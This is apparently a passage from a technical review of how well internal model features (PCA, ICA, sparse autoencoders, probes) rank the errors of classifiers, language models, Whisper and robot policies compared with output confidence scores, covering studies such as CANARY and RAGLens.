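*Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (2026) describes a test of this kind for SAE features. The researchers divided a language model's multiple-choice answers into four groups by whether the answer was correct and whether its entropy was above or below a threshold. One comparison holds correctness fixed and varies confidence, and the other holds confidence fixed and varies correctness. Features significant only in the second comparison count as "pure incorrectness" features. But confidence can still vary widely on each side of a single threshold, so some of these features might still track that variation.

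### Evidence from classifiers

Software engineers call the owner's problem test input prioritisation. Early methods adapted the idea of code coverage by prioritising inputs that activate many neurons. Later ones measured surprise, or how far an input's activations lie from those of the training data. *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (Weiss and Tonella, 2022) compared 39 methods on three image datasets and one set of film reviews, with 100 models trained for each dataset.

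They measured each ranking by its average percentage of faults detected (APFD). For N inputs,

APFD = 1 − (average position of an error in the list)/N + 1/(2N)

A random order scores about 50%. A perfect order scores 1 − r/2, where r is the overall error rate, so the figure can't reach 100% for a model that makes errors. It converts to the AUROC of the same ranking:

AUROC = (APFD − r/2)/(1 − r)

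On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the four output scores had APFDs between 70.6% and 71.0%. The best surprise measure reached 61.2%, and most coverage methods were close to 50%. At the models' error rate of about 31%, these figures correspond to AUROCs of roughly 0.80 for the output scores and 0.66 for the surprise measure. DeepGini took about three seconds, and the surprise measure took 19 minutes. Across the study, Weiss and Tonella found no significant difference between DeepGini and the simplest output scores. On the film reviews, the four output scores had identical APFDs, which is always the case with only two classes.

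This made output scores the baseline for newer methods to beat, but the study is now four years old and its internal methods were crude. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer method, DuFP, against 23 existing techniques, 22 of which were in the ranking experiment. It used four image and two text datasets, each in clean, corrupted and adversarial versions. Adversarial inputs are ones that an attacker has altered slightly to cause a wrong answer.

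DuFP compares an input's last-but-one-layer activation with those of labelled training examples. For each class c, it estimates the density f(h | c) from the distance to nearby examples of that class, and uses the densities to estimate the probability of each class. It then combines two scores:

- ambiguity, the estimated probability of the strongest rival class divided by that of the predicted class
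- atypicality, 1/f(h | predicted class)

DuFP ranked first in 14 of the 18 settings and second in the other four. The simple output scores still did better than most of the newer methods, with average ranks of 5.8 to 6.7. Methods designed for prioritisation averaged 5.8 to 10.7, although several ran on only some of the datasets.

DuFP's lead over entropy depended heavily on the kind of input. On clean data, its APFD was between 1.0 and 5.0 percentage points higher. On the adversarial versions of two image datasets, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, the lead was about 15 points, because entropy did little better than a random order.

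Weiss and Tonella had warned of the opposite problem, that output scores easily detect errors caused by attacks that change an image as little as possible, because the wrong class ends up only just ahead of the right one. DeepGini had scored over 98% on adversarial images in the original 2020 experiments. The attacks probably explain the difference, since some of those in the 2026 study can keep altering an image after the answer has changed, until the model is confident in the wrong class. Results on adversarial inputs are therefore weak evidence about ordinary errors.

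The distance that made Gogulapati's ranking worse resembles DuFP's atypicality score and takes no account of a rival class, so that finding need not conflict with DuFP's success. When Li, Chen and colleagues varied the weights of DuFP's two scores, they found that ambiguity contributed most to its performance and atypicality helped less. They usually gave ambiguity a weight of 0.8.

Both studies leave part of the question open. DuFP uses the labels of the whole training set, and the researchers did not run the same density method on output vectors, so some of its lead may come from the labels rather than the activations. Gogulapati's experiment had few confident errors to find, since entropy placed 700 of the 708 errors in the less confident half of the images. The 5,000 images that each method ranked as most reliable included 8 errors for entropy, 34 for entropy combined with distance, and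 48 for distance alone. Both studies show how strong the output control is, but neither used PCA or an SAE, so they did not test learned features against it.

### Evidence from language models

Language models make many confident errors. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, compared semantic entropy with a logistic probe that predicts from the prompt's activations whether the answer will be correct. They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the better method depended on the model:

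| Model | AUROC, semantic entropy | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 |

Many of Qwen's answers, both right and wrong, had a semantic entropy of about zero, so entropy could not separate them. The probe's scores for these answers varied and were often higher for the errors. This is informal evidence of the kind sought in the equal-confidence test. Combining the probe with entropy improved the four models' average AUROC on all three question sets.

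The improvement can matter a lot to an owner who needs a low error rate. On biomedical questions, no entropy method could bring Ministral's error rate among accepted answers down to 15% without rejecting nearly everything, while methods that included the probe could. Phillips and colleagues caution that the combination gives the probe somewhat too much weight because they trained both on the same examples. The probe also learned from labelled errors, unlike semantic entropy, so a probe on output features with the same labels would have been a fairer control.

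Since this probe uses only the prompt, it may largely measure how hard the question is for the model. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests this possibility against a baseline that includes question difficulty, answer length and token probabilities, because long answers and answers with low token probabilities are more often wrong. Early in the model's reasoning, hidden states added little to this baseline for ranking across different questions, but they could help separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. An owner may have no measure of difficulty for new questions, so a probe that estimates it could still be useful.

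Long reasoning requires similar care. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports that the length of the reasoning, the form of the answer and the difficulty of the problem all predicted whether the final answer was correct, so a probe could score well just by detecting them. Adding the hidden-state probe's score to a text-based baseline still raised AUROC, and the confidence interval for the gain excluded zero.

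Some apparent advantages of internal features come from a weak control. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), probes on language models' activations verified answers better than the models' own verdicts did. The output logits already contained most of the information behind this advantage, but the verdicts used a badly placed threshold on the margin between them. For example, suppose the logit for "true" exceeds the logit for "false" by three on true statements and by one on false statements. The model will always answer "true", but a threshold of two would separate the statements perfectly. After similar corrections to the output, the activations added between 0.008 and 0.076 to the AUC.

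A model's stated confidence is an even weaker control. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) asked six models for a confidence score from 0 to 100 after each answer. For one of them, Llama 2 13B, the score had an AUROC of 0.512 on TriviaQA, barely better than guessing. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) describes a probe that detected when a model was continuing a calculation from a corrupted intermediate step, which the model's stated confidence didn't reveal. The probe's developers emphasise that it doesn't necessarily predict wrong answers, and outperforming stated confidence doesn't show that it would outperform token probabilities.

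Liu and colleagues also used the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to the activations of earlier layers to get a rough prediction from each. They computed features such as entropy from these predictions and trained a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) to detect wrong answers. The final layer's entropy and the log-probability of the chosen token were the most important features. But for every model, classifiers trained on all the earlier layers had a higher AUROC than those trained on the final layer alone. This suggests that the earlier predictions contain information the final output lacks, although the earlier layers also supplied many more features. A direct test would have added the earlier layers' features to the final layer's.

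In 11 of 12 comparisons, the logit-lens features also had a higher AUROC than the raw activations of the best layer. For Llama 2 13B on TriviaQA, the logit-lens features reached 0.847 and the raw activations 0.631. The comparison favours the logit lens because its features drew on every layer and token position, while the raw activations came from one layer at the first token of the answer. Still, a basis with access to the model's internals can perform much worse than features as simple as entropy.

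Better summaries of a language model's probabilities can sometimes find errors without using its activations. The model assigns probabilities to the words of its input as well as to its answer. *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight* (Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi, 2025) uses these probabilities to predict whether a model will misjudge idioms, metaphors and similar expressions. Its features include each input token's surprisal, −log₂ P(t_i | earlier tokens), and the entropy of the model's prediction at that point. The baselines were averages over the input, such as mean log-probability.

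For Llama 3.1 8B on one set of metaphors, a small neural network trained on any of the baselines had an F1 score of zero. (F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall.) The new features raised F1 to 21% when computed over the whole sentence, and to 42% with extra features for the expression in question. Someone has to mark where the expression is to compute these extra features.

These F1 scores are hard to interpret as evidence about ranking. A score of zero means that the classifier correctly flagged no errors at its chosen threshold, but its ranking could still be better than chance. On one dataset, every baseline and the sentence-level features reach an F1 of 98.9% for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Flagging every input would give the same figure if the model were wrong about 98% of the time. AUROC would have shown whether the new features improve the ranking. Mi and colleagues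 do show that an average log-probability can be a poor substitute for all the information in the output.

### Describing errors without ranking them better

A basis can be useful even if it adds nothing to the ranking, because ranking by entropy produces a list of likely errors but doesn't explain what they have in common. In the GPT-2 study from the previous section, the top SAE feature led the researchers to the sentences about keys. Even if an output score had ranked those sentences just as well, they would still have had to notice the pattern themselves.

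A description can also expose errors that a confidence ranking puts near the bottom. *Can Scene Text Recognition Read Rare Compositions?* (2026) examines a model that reads words in photographs. On words with the most unusual letter sequences, its average confidence in wrong answers was between 0.890 and 0.953. The model was more confident in its wrong answers on the rarest text than on text of average rarity, although its accuracy on the rarest text was far lower. It tended to replace unfamiliar text with familiar words. An owner who knew this could check rare words whatever the model's confidence. The paper identifies this group by measuring how unusual the text is, so the example shows the value of a good description but not of a learned basis.

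Given this objection, a claim that a basis describes errors needs its own control, such as grouping the errors by the predicted class and the class the model scored second highest. That grouping would reveal that Gogulapati's classifier confuses cats with dogs, but not that a classifier has trouble with dogs in snow, so an internal feature that picks out snow would add information.

Single features may also describe only a small part of what a probe can detect. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), 307 of the 24,576 features of a GPT-2 SAE correlated significantly with whether an answer was correct. None explained more than 6% of the variance in correctness, compared with at least 35% for linear probes. Part of this gap could come from the choice of layer, since the SAE was from layer 6 and probes on GPT-2 worked best at layer 11. But if the signal is spread over hundreds of features, reading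 the descriptions of the top few will leave most errors unexplained.

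## Principal components and whole activations

PCA is a natural first basis to test against the output scores because it takes little compute. A researcher can build an error score from an activation's position along the leading components or from the residual left after reconstructing the activation from those components. The two scores can rank the same inputs very differently.

### Position and residual

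Suppose a classifier's activations have two entries and average (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 3 horizontally and 0.5 vertically. The first principal component is then horizontal, and the researcher keeps only that one. The score distance is the Mahalanobis distance from the average, counting only the components kept:

√(Σ_j z_j²/λ_j)

Here λ_j is the variance along component j. The residual distance is the length of h − ĥ, which in this example is the distance from the horizontal axis.

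| Photograph | Activation | Score distance | Residual distance | Residual distance / length of activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6, 0.1) | 2.00 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| B | (0.5, 2) | 0.17 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| C | (6, 2) | 2.00 | 2.0 | 0.32 |
| D | (1, 0.2) | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

Score distance ranks A and C highest and B lowest, while residual distance ranks B and C highest and A lowest. *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (2008) plots one distance against the other to sort unusual points into types. B belongs to the type that looks ordinary when projected onto the leading components, so a score based only on position along those components would miss it.

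Neither distance alone shows which photographs the classifier gets wrong, so the researcher needs labelled errors. For example, if the horizontal direction separates dogs from wolves, A may be an unmistakable dog, and most errors may lie near zero, where the score distance is smallest. *OpenHalDet* (2026) includes a version of HaloScope, a detector of false answers from language models. This version computes the length of the first K components of each answer's activation, then uses labelled answers to choose K and to decide whether a long or a short vector indicates an error. It then turns these lengths into provisional labels and trains a logistic probe on them, so PCA affects the final score only indirectly.

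The residual distance comes from work on unfamiliar inputs. *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) explains the idea: components fitted to familiar data should reconstruct familiar activations well and unfamiliar ones badly. But the residual distance also depends on how far the activation is from the average:

‖h − ĥ‖ = ‖h − μ‖ sin θ

where θ is the angle between h − μ and the space spanned by the leading components. According to *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025), ‖h − μ‖ is typically larger for familiar inputs, which makes their residuals longer and harder to tell from those of unfamiliar ones. Dividing by the length of the activation reduces the problem. In the table, B and C have equal residuals, but B lies almost at a right angle to the axis and C much closer to it, and the last column separates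 them.

### What a basis can add to the activation

Although PCA and SAEs both start from the activation, they may improve on it, depending on how the researcher uses the features.

A feature basis computes its features from the activation alone, so z = f(h) for some fixed function f. Any score based on z is therefore also a score based on h, because s(z) = s(f(h)). It follows that the best possible ranking from the features can't beat the best possible ranking from the activation. Information theory expresses this as the data processing inequality:

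I(z; e) ≤ I(h; e)

I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other, and e is the error indicator. The two sides are equal when PCA keeps all its components, because the activation can be recovered from them. A basis that leaves a residual may lose information about errors.

The inequality assumes a reader (whatever turns the features into a score) that can use any function of its input. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an intercepted message in code. The message contains the enemy's plans, but someone without the computing power to decrypt it learns nothing, so decryption creates usable information. The paper defines a measure for a restricted family V of readers, such as all linear probes:

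I_V(h → e) = H_V(e) − H_V(e | h)

H_V(e | h) is the lowest average log loss that a reader in V can achieve when given h, and H_V(e) is the lowest without h. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that, under this measure, a transformed input often has more usable information than the original, because the transformation makes existing information easier to use.

In the previous section's two-class example, a linear probe could recover the model's confidence from SAE features but not from PCA features. PCA never gives a linear probe access to new scores, because

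βᵀUᵀ(h − μ) = (Uβ)ᵀh + constant

so every linear probe on principal components is also a linear probe on the activation. If the researcher keeps all the components at their original scale, even an L2 penalty makes no difference, since Uβ has the same length as β.

A basis can also help a probe that uses only a few features. Suppose errors depend on the average of 512 neurons that vary independently and equally. Each neuron's correlation with that average is only 0.04, so a probe restricted to five neurons would be nearly useless. If the basis included the average as a direction, the probe would need only that one feature.

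With few labels, a basis can help by limiting what a probe can learn. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) trained probes to detect language model responses with claims that the supplied documents don't support. The documents, question and response were passed through a separate "observer" model, and the probe used that model's activations, averaged over the response. The averaged activations had 2,048 to 5,120 entries, depending on the observer, and the training set had 15,090 labelled responses. Without control on the probe's capacity, its AUROC was 0.087 to 0.202 higher on the training responses than on the test responses. With 512 principal components, the gap fell to between 0.009 and 0.013, and the test AUROC was 0.879 to 0.894.

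But Rathmayr and colleagues did not need PCA. When they tuned the strength of the L2 penalty on the whole activation instead, the test results were marginally better. PCA had only restricted the probe, which a well-chosen penalty could do too. PCA did save them from tuning the penalty, although they chose to keep 512 components by looking at test results. With 256 components, AUROC would have been at most 0.007 lower. The probe detected another model's unsupported claims rather than the observer's own errors, but the same reasoning about capacity applies to both.

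A claim that a basis is good for finding errors must therefore specify the method that reads the features and the number of labels. For example, a researcher can test whether a linear probe with 500 labels ranks errors better from SAE features than from the activation. This may be true even though the features never contain more information about errors than the activation does. The whole activation is thus the natural reference for any basis, provided that the researcher tunes the probe's penalty separately for the basis and the activation.

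A fair comparison between SAE features and raw activations must start from the same activations for both. If a researcher takes each SAE feature's highest value over all tokens but averages the raw activations, the features may perform better only because averaging discarded a signal that appeared on a few tokens. The data processing inequality doesn't rule this out, because the features cannot be computed from the average.

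### CANARY

*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) uses the PCA residual to look for confident errors by image classifiers. Their detector, CANARY, adds a score from the residual to the classifier's top probability.

They start from the fact that the top probability is a single number. Near any given activation, a small step in one direction changes it most, and small steps at right angles to that direction barely change it. Activations in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, have 768 entries, which leaves 767 directions that have little effect on the top probability. Those directions may or may not contain information about errors.

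Many detectors measure distances between activations but add little information beyond the top probability. Shin and Kim attribute this to training, which should concentrate the differences between classes in the directions the classifier's final layer uses. Distances between whole activations then mostly reflect these differences. An image far from its predicted class is often close to another class, in which case the top probability is already low.

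Their experiments support this. On ViT-B/16, comparing an image's residual with those of its predicted class, instead of all classes together, raised the AUROC of the residual score alone by 5.6 percentage points. Combining the score with the top probability reduced this gain to about 0.2 points. They also tested the residual distance from kernel PCA, a nonlinear version of PCA, on four classifiers. Its AUROC was between 0.68 and 0.75, compared with 0.83 to 0.85 for the top probability, and adding it to the top probability lowered AUROC in six of eight cases.

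CANARY works in four steps:

1. Fit PCA to the last-but-one-layer activations of correctly classified training images, and remove the first K = 512 components from every activation.
2. Measure the distance from a new image's residual to the 100th-nearest residual among the training images of its predicted class.
3. Convert this distance to s_r, the share of correctly classified validation images with a larger distance. Convert the top probability in the same way to s_m, so that a more confident answer has a higher s_m.
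4. Combine the two, using labelled validation images to choose the weight w:

S = w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r

The owner would check the images with the lowest S first. With w = 0.8, an image with s_m = 0.9 and an ordinary residual (s_r = 0.5) gets S = −0.22. If its residual is very unusual (s_r = 0.01), S drops to −1.01, close to the −1.10 for an image with a much less confident answer (s_m = 0.3) and an ordinary residual. A very unusual residual can therefore move an image with a confident answer far up the list.

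The nearest-neighbour distance avoids assumptions about the shape of the residuals' distribution. In some classifiers the residuals were close to Gaussian, and in others extreme values were much more common. No formula based on means and covariances worked best for all six classifiers tested, but the nearest-neighbour distance was the best or within 0.006 AUROC of the best.

The main experiments used five classifiers trained on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They tested each one on 77 kinds of altered or unusual images: 15 types of corruption at five strengths (ImageNet-C), natural photographs that tend to fool classifiers (ImageNet-A), and renditions such as drawings (ImageNet-R). The table gives average AUROCs over the 77 kinds, sorted by how well the top probability ranks errors on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

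| Classifier | Top probability, ordinary photographs | Top probability, 77 kinds | CANARY, 77 kinds | Gain | Weight w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.878 | 0.8537 | 0.8545 | 0.0008 | 0.95 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.876 | 0.8389 | 0.8401 | 0.0012 | 0.95 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.871 | 0.8531 | 0.8576 | 0.0045 | 0.80 |
| Swin-B | 0.861 | 0.8298 | 0.8377 | 0.0079 | 0.80 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.848 | 0.8318 | 0.8406 | 0.0088 | 0.70 |

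The gains are small but consistent. CANARY's AUROC was at least as high as the top probability's in 379 of the 385 combinations of classifier and image kind, and the largest loss was 0.0002. Among the classifiers in the table, the largest gain was for EfficientNet-B4 on ImageNet-R, from 0.813 to 0.841. Shin and Kim's main measure averages the error rate among accepted images over all cut-offs and subtracts the lowest value the classifier's accuracy allows. CANARY reduced this by 11% for EfficientNet-B4 but by less than 1% for ViT-B/16. On average, it beat all 19 other methods on the five classifiers, except for a near-tie on ResNet-50.

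Rival methods did better than CANARY in some other tests. On ObjectNet, a separate set of photographs, a version of the Mahalanobis distance reached 0.822 for Swin-B, compared with 0.809 for CANARY. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the residual alone had an AUROC of only about 0.55 to 0.57, and CANARY gained 0.0045 on one classifier and 0.0011 on another. Overall AUROC doesn't show how many of the errors CANARY moved up the list were confident ones. Measuring AUROC within narrow bands of top probability would have tested that directly.

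Shin and Kim found that CANARY helps more when the top probability is worse at ranking errors on ordinary photographs, a pattern in the table that they call the headroom law. An owner could use it to predict whether CANARY is worth installing. They also compared two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed in their final training. The version whose top probability ranked errors less well (0.865 compared with 0.878) gained 0.0042 from CANARY, while the other gained 0.0008. The architecture can't explain this difference because both versions share it, but the difference in training also changed the activations, so the residuals may have differed in quality too.

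CANARY can't find an error that doesn't affect the residual. If an image of a husky produced exactly the same activation as a typical image of a wolf, it would have a high top probability and an ordinary residual.

PCA seems to contribute little to the combined score. When Shin and Kim varied K from zero, which leaves the whole centred activation as the residual, to 90% of the activation's dimensions, the combined AUROC never changed by more than 0.0021 on any of the five classifiers. For Swin-B it changed by less than 0.001 between K = 0 and K = 512, so most of the 0.0079 gain would have remained without PCA. The gains for ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50 are too small for this comparison to show much. Shin and Kim argue that a small K leaves class differences in the residual, but that these add nothing once the top probability is included. This fits their account of redundancy, but it also means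 that avoiding redundancy doesn't require removing the leading components. PCA's clearest benefit here is reduced storage, since CANARY stores 256 numbers per training image for ViT-B/16 instead of 768.

### PCA and SAE residuals

Shin and Kim also replaced PCA with a TopK SAE with 6,144 features, 32 of them active for each image. They compared the two on ViT-B/16 using only the nearest-neighbour score, without the top probability.

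| Basis | Variance left unexplained | AUROC of residual score |
|---|---|---|
| PCA, 256 components | 27.8% | 0.766 |
| TopK SAE, 32 active features | 26.2% | 0.726 |

The SAE reconstructed the activations slightly better, but its residuals were worse at ranking errors. Both scores were well below the AUROC of 0.878 for the classifier's top probability.

In their explanation, PCA removes the same directions from every activation, so the residuals remain comparable. An SAE chooses different directions for each image, so two similar images can leave very different residuals. Suppose a dictionary has one horizontal and one vertical direction, and only the stronger feature is active for each image. The activations (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1) are 0.14 apart. The SAE removes the horizontal part of the first and the vertical part of the second, leaving (0, 0.9) and (0.9, 0), which are 1.27 apart. Removing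 the horizontal part of both, as PCA might, leaves them 0.1 apart. PCA residuals can never be further apart than the original activations, but SAE residuals can, which would scatter the clusters that a nearest-neighbour score relies on.

Shin and Kim conclude that any fixed basis would work about equally well. They tested PCA, an ordinary autoencoder and a variational autoencoder (a version that adds noise during training), and the three AUROCs were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Fitting PCA to activations scaled to equal length changed CANARY's combined AUROC by at most 0.0007 on four classifiers. But all of these bases adapt to the data, so removing a randomly chosen set of directions would have tested their conclusion more directly.

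The result is good evidence against using SAE residuals in this score, but it doesn't show which basis is better for finding errors. CANARY's rule uses only what the SAE fails to reconstruct, not the SAE's 6,144 features. A probe on those features might rank errors well, and it would not need the residuals of similar images to be close together.

Part of PCA's lead may also disappear when the residual score is combined with the top probability. Using 512 components instead of 256 gave PCA's own score an AUROC of 0.747, which halved its lead over the SAE. According to Shin and Kim, changing the number of components mainly affects information about class differences, which the top probability already provides. The comparison covers one SAE and one classifier, so other dictionary sizes or numbers of active features could give different results.

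In language models, matching bases by the variance they explain can also be misleading, because of the dominant first component mentioned earlier. If that component holds a share v of the variance, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is about 1/(1 − v) times the unexplained share of the total, according to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. With v = 0.9, an SAE that leaves 2% of the total variance unexplained would leave 20% of the remaining variance unexplained. The SAEs in that study, with 64 active features, left 12% to 33% of the remaining variance unexplained, though they still reconstructed it better than PCA with 64 components.

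### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) gives another basis without training a dictionary. It first centres the activations and rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction, then rotates the axes to make the distribution of values along each one as far from Gaussian as possible. One sign of a non-Gaussian direction is high excess kurtosis, which is zero for a Gaussian and large when a feature is near its average on most inputs but far from it on a few.

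ICA could suit rare failure modes. A feature equal to 1 on the owner's 60 photographs of dogs in snow and 0 on the other 9,940 has a variance of only 0.006, so PCA might rank its direction very low. Its excess kurtosis is about 162, the sort of high value ICA is designed to find.

ICA has at most as many components as the activation has entries. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) fitted it to one million activations from each layer of three language models. The standard algorithm converged on only two of GPT-2 small's 12 layers. They raised this to ten by scaling each activation to length 1 and accepting a layer when 95% of its components had stabilised. The scaling discards each activation's length, so these components would miss any errors that only the length reveals.

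To test the components, they trained linear probes on a limited number of features to recognise concepts such as the topic of a news story. ICA did about as well as publicly available SAEs and better than PCA. They split every ICA and PCA component into a positive and a negative half, which gave both methods a step like the SAE's ReLU, so PCA's disadvantage can't be due to lacking one. The labels in this test were concepts, not model errors, so whether ICA would also help a probe find errors remains open.

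If ICA keeps every component, a linear probe without a penalty can produce the same scores from the ICA components as from the scaled activation, so any benefit has to come from using few features or few labels. ICA would also leave CANARY's reconstruction residuals the same as PCA's if it took the same K leading principal components as input, because it would only rescale and rotate the axes within the space they span.

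## Sparse autoencoder features as predictors of error

The CANARY paper tested an SAE that did badly at ranking errors, but it scored each image only by what the SAE failed to reconstruct. The SAE's features may predict errors better. If a few features provide most of the predictive signal, the owner of a classifier can rank inputs with those features, check what each one responds to, and drop any whose link to errors looks accidental. If the signal is spread over hundreds of features, the ranking may be just as good, but there would be too many features to check by hand.

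### Concentrated and spread-out signals

Let r_j be the correlation between feature j and the error indicator e(x), so that r_j² is the share of the variance in errors that the feature explains alone. If the features are uncorrelated with each other, the best linear combination of them explains the sum of these shares:

R² = Σ_j r_j²

Five features that each explain 7% of the error explain 35% together, as do 350 features that each explain 0.1%. The two sets can rank inputs equally well, but only the set of five is small enough for the model's owner to read.

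A signal can be concentrated in one basis and spread out in another. In the earlier example, where errors depend on the average of 512 neurons, the signal lies along a single direction, but no single neuron predicts the errors well. A dictionary can have the same problem if none of its directions is close to the one that predicts the errors, and a probe then has to combine many features to approximate that direction.

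Researchers usually test for concentration by ranking the features by usefulness, keeping the top k, and plotting AUROC or accuracy against k. The curve tends to flatten for any basis because the most useful features come first. Flattening supports the SAE only if another basis needs more features to perform as well with the same selection rule and kind of probe.

### Unsupported claims in a language model's answers

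In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model answers a question using documents that a search has found. The model may still add claims that the documents don't support. Xiong, He and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, built a detector for such answers, RAGLens, which works in four steps:

1. Run each answer through the model together with its documents, and compute the SAE features at every token of the answer.
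2. Keep each feature's highest value over the answer.
3. Sort each feature's values into 50 bins, estimate the feature's mutual information with the label (supported or unsupported), and keep the top 1,000 features.
4. Fit a generalised additive model to these features:

log(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ_j f_j(z_j)

Here p is the estimated probability that the answer contains an unsupported claim, and each f_j is a curve learned from the data. A logistic probe is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

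Taking the highest value helps with features that fire rarely. Suppose a feature fires on one token in 500 in unsupported answers and one in 2,000 in supported ones. The chance that it fires at least once in T tokens is 1 − (1 − p)^T, where p is now the chance per token. At 100 tokens, this is 18% for unsupported answers and 5% for supported ones. But it rises to 14% for a supported answer of 300 tokens, so the highest value partly reflects length. A score based on length alone would have been a useful control.

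On RAGTruth, a set of human-labeled answers, RAGLens with Llama 2 7B had an AUROC of 0.841, and on a second set, Dolly, it had 0.876. The best competing scores were 0.746 and 0.795. With Llama 2 13B, the lead on RAGTruth was smaller, at 0.896 against 0.850 for an output-only score, the probability the model gives when asked whether its answer is true. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the SAE, because RAGLens also uses its own pooling and classifier. Replacing that classifier, an additive model, with a logistic probe lowered AUROC by 0.036 to 0.053 on the three parts of RAGTruth.

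Xiong and colleagues ran a better test, which kept the pipeline and changed only the basis. They replaced the SAE features with the entries of the activation vector, selected by the same rule and fed to the same kind of model. The two bases performed about equally well when many features were used. As the number shrank, accuracy fell faster with the activation entries, especially on two sets of summaries, AggreFact and TofuEval. This is direct evidence that the SAE concentrates the signal in fewer features.

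Two details weaken the case for the SAE. Other models wrote the summaries in AggreFact and TofuEval, so the SAE's clearest advantage comes from detecting mistakes that Llama 2 didn't make. Pooling by taking the maximum over tokens may also favour the SAE. The maximum ignores cases where a neuron signals a problem by dropping far below its usual value, whereas an SAE can have separate features for increases and decreases.

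Another of their experiments suggests that sparsity may not be what helps. Using the values of Wh + b, before the SAE sets most of them to zero, improved the balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) for Llama 3.2 1B on all three datasets, from 0.761 to 0.781, from 0.694 to 0.731 and from 0.564 to 0.687, so setting values to zero discarded useful information. A dictionary with random directions would test whether the learned directions help, but Xiong and colleagues did not report this control or a comparison with PCA. They compared their selected features with random picks from the same starting set, which tests the selection rule and not the SAE.

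Some of the features are easy to interpret. One in Llama 3.1 8B fires on numbers and dates that the documents don't support, such as "at the age of 34" when they never mention an age. But a person who reads the top ten features of a detector with 1,000 will understand only part of its score.

The list of features also depends on the data used to choose it. With Llama 2 7B, a detector trained on AggreFact had an AUROC of 0.833 on that dataset but 0.533 on RAGTruth. A detector trained on RAGTruth, which mixes three kinds of task, had an AUROC of 0.802 on AggreFact.

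### Speech recognition and robots

Three studies compare SAE features with whole activations in speech recognition and robot control. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) examines Whisper, a speech recogniser that often writes fluent sentences when a recording contains no speech. The other two studies examine vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (Rogers, Lin and Brown, 2026) studies OpenVLA, and *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) tests several models, including π0.5.

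| Model | What the probe predicts | AUROC, SAE features | AUROC, whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper small | Invented text | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Whisper large-v3 | Invented text | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| OpenVLA | Final outcome, at any step | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| OpenVLA | Final outcome, while recovery is still possible | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| π0.5 | Failure during the attempt | 0.991 | 0.988 |

The differences are small. The largest is for OpenVLA while recovery is still possible, and even there the 95% intervals overlap widely (0.62 to 0.79 for the SAE and 0.57 to 0.74 for the activation). SAE features thus keep most of the information about errors but improve the ranking little or not at all, so the case for using them depends on whether the list is short and readable.

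**Whisper.** Aparin and colleagues trained logistic probes on about 62,000 recordings without speech and tested them on about 27,000 others. The table gives averages over all of Whisper's encoder layers. When they kept only the features with the largest probe weights, AUROC levelled off at 50 to 100 features, out of 6,144 for the small model and 10,240 for the large one. They conclude that 10 to 25 features are enough for near-optimal detection, but they chose those numbers for changing Whisper's behaviour. They don't give the same curve for Whisper's neurons or for principal components, so the result doesn't show that the SAE concentrates the signal better than another basis would.

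The labels are a bigger problem. Whisper discards a transcript if its estimated probability of silence or noise is above 0.6 and the average log-probability of the text is below −1. Aparin and colleagues count a recording as an error if its transcript passes this filter. These two output scores therefore determine every label, so a rule based on them would predict the labels perfectly. The probe is useful because it works before Whisper writes any text, but the study can't show that internal features contain information missing from the output.

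The large model's apparent gain also needs checking. Its five test results for whole activations are identical whether the probe was trained on one dataset or on all three combined, which may be a copying error. The researchers also pooled the two inputs differently, averaging the activations over the whole recording but each SAE feature only over the moments when it was active.

Rogers and colleagues used OpenVLA to control a simulated robot 50 times on each of ten household tasks, and it succeeded in 51.6% of the 500 attempts. Their SAE had 2,048 features, 64 of them active at a time. For each feature, they scored every attempt by the feature's highest average activation over any 40 consecutive steps, then looked at the 30 attempts with the highest scores. The robot failed in 29 of the 30 attempts for feature 480 and succeeded in 28 of the 30 for feature 1578.

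Luck alone is very unlikely to explain feature 480's failure count. If every attempt had a 48.4% chance of failing, the chance that any of 2,048 unrelated features would reach 29 failures is about 1 in 40,000. The feature's lift is 2.0, close to the maximum of 2.07 possible at this failure rate. The same attempts were used to pick the feature and to count its failures, so its lift would probably be slightly lower on new attempts.

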